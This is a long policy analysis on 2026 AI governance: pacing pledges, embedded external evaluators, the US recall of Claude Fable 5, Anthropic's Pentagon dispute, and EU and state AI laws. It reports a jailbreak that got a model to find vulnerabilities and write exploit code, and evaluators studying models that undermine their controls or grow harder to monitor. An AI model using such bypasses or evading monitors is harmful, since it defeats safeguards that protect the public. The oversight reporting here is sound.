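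Both companies also had a lot of money at stake in the timing. In September they were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* observed that each new capability could help justify a higher valuation or further investment. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale on 19 November and announced the pretraining delay on 30 November. The sale may have made it easier to wait, but the share price now gives the company's leaders a daily reason to worry about falling behind.

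### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, which he called the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. He compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Altman replied the same day that this was a great idea and that "we will do the same".

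Tests of finished models can miss the dangers that such access is meant to reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which tests of the model alone cannot check. Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this argument, but the July attack supports it.

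Anthropic has gone further in carrying out the promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

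UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can publish without permission. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level, where it conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

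OpenAI's version started a month later and is more limited. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research laboratory, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish them.

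OpenAI decides what each group needs to see, so the access is wide but limited to a particular question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is a useful protection because, if OpenAI withheld the most important records, Apollo Research could at least tell readers that its conclusions were incomplete.

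Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning the stronger pledge of 12 September. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, and it could still grow into full access. As of November, though, it was narrower than Anthropic's arrangement, which Altman had promised to match.

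Anthropic's arrangement has gaps as well. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks neither company provides everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found a similar problem in arms inspections, where the access needed to detect cheating can reveal too much else. A company can lower that risk by giving access to a non-profit instead of a competitor, but only if it trusts the non-profit's staff to keep its secrets.

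The evaluators could in principle determine whether Anthropic really delayed its next model. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices and would have a good chance of noticing a large training run in December. It is less certain that they could say so publicly, because Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. They also can't order the company to stop. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), an Argentine commentary, argued in September that Anthropic had promised on its own only to let others watch, while any real slowdown depended on rivals and governments. Anthropic's pretraining delay in November partly answered that objection.

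### Meta's doubts and the critics who want more

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, a company should stop when it finds a problem with its own model, but others need not, which would avoid delaying useful products with no known fault.

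Pausing works only if each developer finds its own problems in time. Meta's August incident involved a model it had recently released, and Google's incident became public four months after it happened. Amodei therefore argued that every frontier company should behave as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. More than 1,000 technology workers had already signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, and some of Anthropic's senior leaders were among the signers of a letter on pacing.

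Other critics think Anthropic itself is going much too fast. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading and demanded a ban on using AI to build ever more capable AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke there. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

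Amodei replies that "pacing does not mean halting". He believes that AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. The question matters because fear of authoritarian rivals is a reason not to pause alone, but a much weaker one if those rivals pause too.

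Amodei saw little use in slowing down in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He supports slowing down now because today's models show many of the failures that researchers need to understand, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is about 12% of one extra year, or 6% of two.

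## What happens when a government imposes a limit or wants one lifted?

In 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic for opposite reasons. It restricted two of the company's models after learning of a way around their safeguards, and it excluded Anthropic from defence contracts because the company would not drop two restrictions on military use.

### A voluntary review before release

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Agencies can have access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, administers classified benchmarks for the review, according to the law firm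 Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Secret tests are harder to train for, but they may leave a developer unsure why its model did badly.

The administration had hesitated over even a voluntary scheme. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that technology leaders had already gathered at the White House when he pulled the earlier version.

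A developer that skips the review breaks no rule. Thirty days is about a third of a three-month lead, so a developer that expects its rivals to skip the review has a reason to skip it too. But the government has harsher powers, and used one ten days later, which gives developers a reason to take part.

### The Fable 5 directive

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong filters against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against cyberattacks. Anthropic says that testers, including some from the US and British governments, spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

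The main dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both; Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

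The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, known as a "deemed export". An internet address may show which country a user is in, but not their citizenship. Many people also reach Claude through other companies' software, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, so Anthropic may not know who is making a request.

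The directive took effect immediately, which left no time to build a system for checking users' nationality. A hurried check would have made many mistakes. If 30 million foreign nationals had been using the model and the check had missed 1% of them, 300,000 people would have kept prohibited access. Anthropic instead shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

### Was the flaw serious enough?

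Most of what the public knows about the government's concern comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The government issued the directive after learning of their report.

Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow and that other models could do the same things. In its tests, older and less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic argued that recalling models over flaws like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can yet block every jailbreak. It also objected that the government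 had acted without a transparent process set out in statute.

The design of the safeguards supports the claim that the flaw was minor. As a safety margin, Fable 5's filters block many requests that are probably harmless and allow only those that look clearly safe. Anthropic says the Amazon technique only got through requests within this margin, which involved routine defensive work. A "universal" jailbreak would have been much worse because it would open up a wide range of harmful abilities, but nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

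Still, officials had some reason to be alarmed. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. The comparison with older models shows that the outputs in the report were not unusual, but a cleverer version of the technique might have produced more dangerous ones. An official who learned of a bypass within three days of the launch might not have wanted to wait to see whether it would. But the government could have made this case publicly, or at least in its letter to Anthropic.

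Anthropic answered the concern by training a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 resists others. Even for that technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic also says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

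According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the original safeguards that strong, it's harder to see why the model had to go offline while Anthropic improved them.

The two sides had no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Such a scale would make disputes easier to settle, though the companies drafting it have an interest in making recalls hard to justify.

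### What export controls can and cannot do

Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued it. Export controls let the department act within a day, but they fit the danger poorly because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The directive stopped Americans only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users. A company that had already checked its users' citizenship could have obeyed the directive and still left every American user able to exploit the flaw.

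It is also debatable whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but no copy of the model. The controls ended before any court ruled on that question. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway if the department relied on its main export statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review, though a company can still bring constitutional claims.

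Anthropic negotiated with the government over the export controls on its models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the models no longer needed an export licence, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised early access to important new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for their research. The order of 2 June had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic had a strong reason to offer it after losing its best public model for nearly three weeks. Some of these commitments continued work it was already doing, so the directive doesn't explain all of them.

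Mythos 5 stayed under tighter restrictions after the controls ended. The Tech Portal reported in July that only a limited number of vetted US organisations could use it, and that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for foreign partners.

### The Pentagon's demand

In the dispute over military use, which began earlier, the government wanted Anthropic to loosen the restrictions on its model. Since March 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using a version of Claude made for national security work. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. The terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

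These limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) finds that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used the model. Anthropic might therefore never have known if the department had broken them. The department had accepted the limits while giving the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

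In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and Anthropic could still think it wrong.

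On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from certain government contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

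Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

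Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. If they did say this, his objection is reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's approval during an operation.

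The memo's other evidence was weaker. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The government's lawyers also cited Claude's refusal of some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. By August the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it.

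The best argument for the Pentagon is that a supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology the military depends on. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, and it doesn't depend on sabotage. Elected governments, not companies, are also supposed to decide how a country fights. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether the government could do more than decline to buy Claude.

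### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had designated it under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the government had publicly used these powers only once before.

| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
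|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Harmless, since Anthropic could respond later |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

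The rulings can both be right about their statutes, because the statutes are worded differently. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to include honest changes, so Anthropic's shaping of Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version was enough for the law to apply. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the words around "manipulate" limited it to deceptive and subversive acts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, in her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

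The majority's reading could apply to every AI developer, because each can change its next model through training. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but Anthropic's refusal set it apart. The majority could reply that a company that openly opposes certain uses is more likely to train a model that resists them. Even so, its reading could apply well beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

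Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the department could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But cancelling its own purchases would not have removed Claude from its contractors' work. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department could cut off Claude entirely instead of investigating how each contractor used it.

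The two courts' accounts of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit is right that the deadline concerned a contract term, and Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by accepting it, however much it had criticised the government. But a disagreement over terms doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which Section 3252 gave him no power to do. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", and Michael, in his memo, counted its "hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, had stronger evidence of retaliation partly because she was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's public orders.

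The split leaves Anthropic excluded from defence supply chains under FASCSA, while Lin's injunction blocks the designation under Section 3252 and the related orders. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

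The full court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Such requests usually fail, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How did other developers respond?

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The California ruling does not set out the terms of OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo that the ruling describes. So OpenAI seems to have obtained some kind of protection, though the companies disagreed about whether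 it had any value.

OpenAI gained from Anthropic's restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about Claude's own reliability, which a rival's contract doesn't improve. That part of the objection still applies even if, as someone could argue, the refusal achieved little because the Pentagon could get similar services elsewhere.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, signing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and four technology trade associations filed another, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The employees had reason to worry about the precedent even if their companies were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same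 designation.

### Who gets to define the risk?

The executive branch defined the risk in both disputes. The Commerce Department found Anthropic's filters too weak in June, while the Pentagon found the company's terms too strict. These positions were more consistent than they look, because the government wanted foreigners and criminals to have less access to powerful models and its own forces to have more. A developer can't satisfy such a government just by being more or less cautious.

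Anthropic had very different options in the two cases. In the Fable 5 case, it could fix a specific flaw and offer to cooperate, and the controls ended after 18 days. The Pentagon wanted it to give up the limits themselves, so it had no comparable flaw to fix. It went to court, which made the government's reasons public, but the exclusion under FASCSA was still in force after more than eight months. In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

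The Fable 5 shutdown shows that government testing before a launch doesn't protect a model from recall afterwards. A developer that can restrict access for particular groups of users may be able to obey an order without shutting everyone out, though collecting proof of citizenship intrudes on users' privacy. Knowing before the launch what older models can do also helps, because that evidence was central to Anthropic's defence.

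Stating its limits early didn't protect Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, which had accepted them before changing its policy. Giving up technical control over a delivered model didn't protect the company either, because the D.C. Circuit considered how it would train the next one. While that ruling stands, a developer that wants to keep such limits may have to stay out of defence work. Other developers may decide not to adopt limits that a future government could dislike.

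A limit set by Congress would put developers in a stronger position. If a law banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude that use, and no supplier would have to risk its business by insisting on that exclusion.

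## How have binding AI laws been resisted, delayed and enforced?

Congress has not passed a law limiting frontier AI, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have. The EU can order a company to take a dangerous model off the market. The state laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. The Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws since 2025.

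### What must developers do under the EU's AI Act?

Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The dangers include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

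The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a report on those risks before release. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

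Each company defines acceptable risk for itself, as under the Seoul commitments, but here a regulator can examine the company's reasoning and order it to do more.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, arguing that other parts would harm innovation. Meta did not sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Both companies must still meet the Act's requirements.

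### What the EU postponed and what it enforced

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause its rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but left the general-purpose rules on schedule.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
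|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |

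Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow for high-risk systems weren't ready. The delay is weak evidence of how willing the EU is to limit dangerous capabilities, because those mostly fall under the general-purpose rules.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order changes and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

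These fines are large enough to change a company's calculation. In the earlier example, a penalty had to exceed $250 million to deter a developer from skipping an evaluation. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover exceeds that sum for any company with turnover above about $8.3 billion. Under California's SB 53, the state would need to prove more than 250 separate violations to exceed it.

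The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler represents companies that deal with the office and 29 August was a Saturday.

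One set of requests concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.

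In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had not announced any fines or model restrictions under these rules.

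A regulator can reasonably ask questions before imposing a fine, and it might lose in court if it acted on weak evidence. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and four months have already passed. Three groups and several members of the European Parliament have urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check companies' claims about themselves, such as how much computing power they use, because the strictest duties depend on those claims.

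The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff to check those claims just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the AI Office. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Restricting an American AI model would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

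### From stopping a release to disclosing a risk

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53. It would have forbidden a developer to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The later laws kept its requirement for a written safety plan but dropped its strongest provisions.

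| Provision | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
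| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million for a model whose computing power cost $1 billion, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's fines are far smaller, but the state can seek them even when a developer only fails to publish a required document. SB 53 also requires regular summaries of risks from internal use, which SB 1047 did not.

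Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold, so the important difference was how much the law required. This is partly consistent with his objection, because a disclosure rule does less damage than a ban if it covers the wrong models.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change without a veto. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments, modelled on SB 53, that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

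Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Disclosure, he says, would provide evidence for better laws later.

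Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with outside checks, which SB 53 leaves out. SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify AI developers and give them some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill would let the state stop a release.

### Lobbying, money and lawsuits

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that rules on frontier AI should come from the federal government. Lobbyists have had mixed results since. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

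Companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation.

The money did not keep AI from becoming unpopular. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in the November midterms, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress. This makes it harder to pass a law that only weakens state rules, though it isn't necessarily a defeat for Leading the Future, which backs candidates from both parties.

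A lawsuit may have helped push Colorado to replace its AI law before any court ruled on it. The law, passed in 2024, targeted discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026) reports that xAI sued to block it and the Justice Department joined the case. On 14 May 2026, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit doesn't fully explain the change, because Colorado had already postponed the original law and its governor had doubts about it from the beginning.

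### The attempt to override state laws

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Supporters first sought pre-emption without offering a national standard in return. Trump's 2025 tax bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

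Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department team solely to contest state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the government judged "onerous" would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's original one. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

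The threat to withhold money can influence a state even if the order is legally weak. A legislature has to decide whether to pass a law years before a court settles the dispute, and a poor rural state may need the broadband money in the meantime.

Members of Congress have since offered more in exchange for pre-emption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, but not how people use it. In return, the largest developers would have faced independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On paper, this was stricter than the disclosure laws it would have replaced, though the audits would also have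 expired after three years.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer groups and a Democratic commission in the House still strongly opposed the draft. In July, the same two members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

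After the midterms, Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. She also plans to add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in January. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support a strict AI law. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone voted. Trump has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal AI legislation, so a strict law probably won't pass unless he changes his mind or many Republicans break with him.

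### Would one national rule be better?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended pre-emption of state AI laws in March 2026 by warning that 50 different state systems threatened innovation and America's lead in the AI race, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The chief economist of CCIA, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so more than 90% of the estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

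The argument against a patchwork of state laws is strongest for a small company that sells hiring software in every state. It is much weaker for frontier developers, because few states have laws on catastrophic risk and the requirements overlap. A company can meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A company with over $500 million in revenue is also unlikely to lose its lead over China by publishing a safety plan.

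If a state banned the release of a dangerous model, its officials could in effect decide for the whole country, because developers can't easily sell a model online in 49 states but not in, say, California. That is a good reason for Congress to control any power to block releases.

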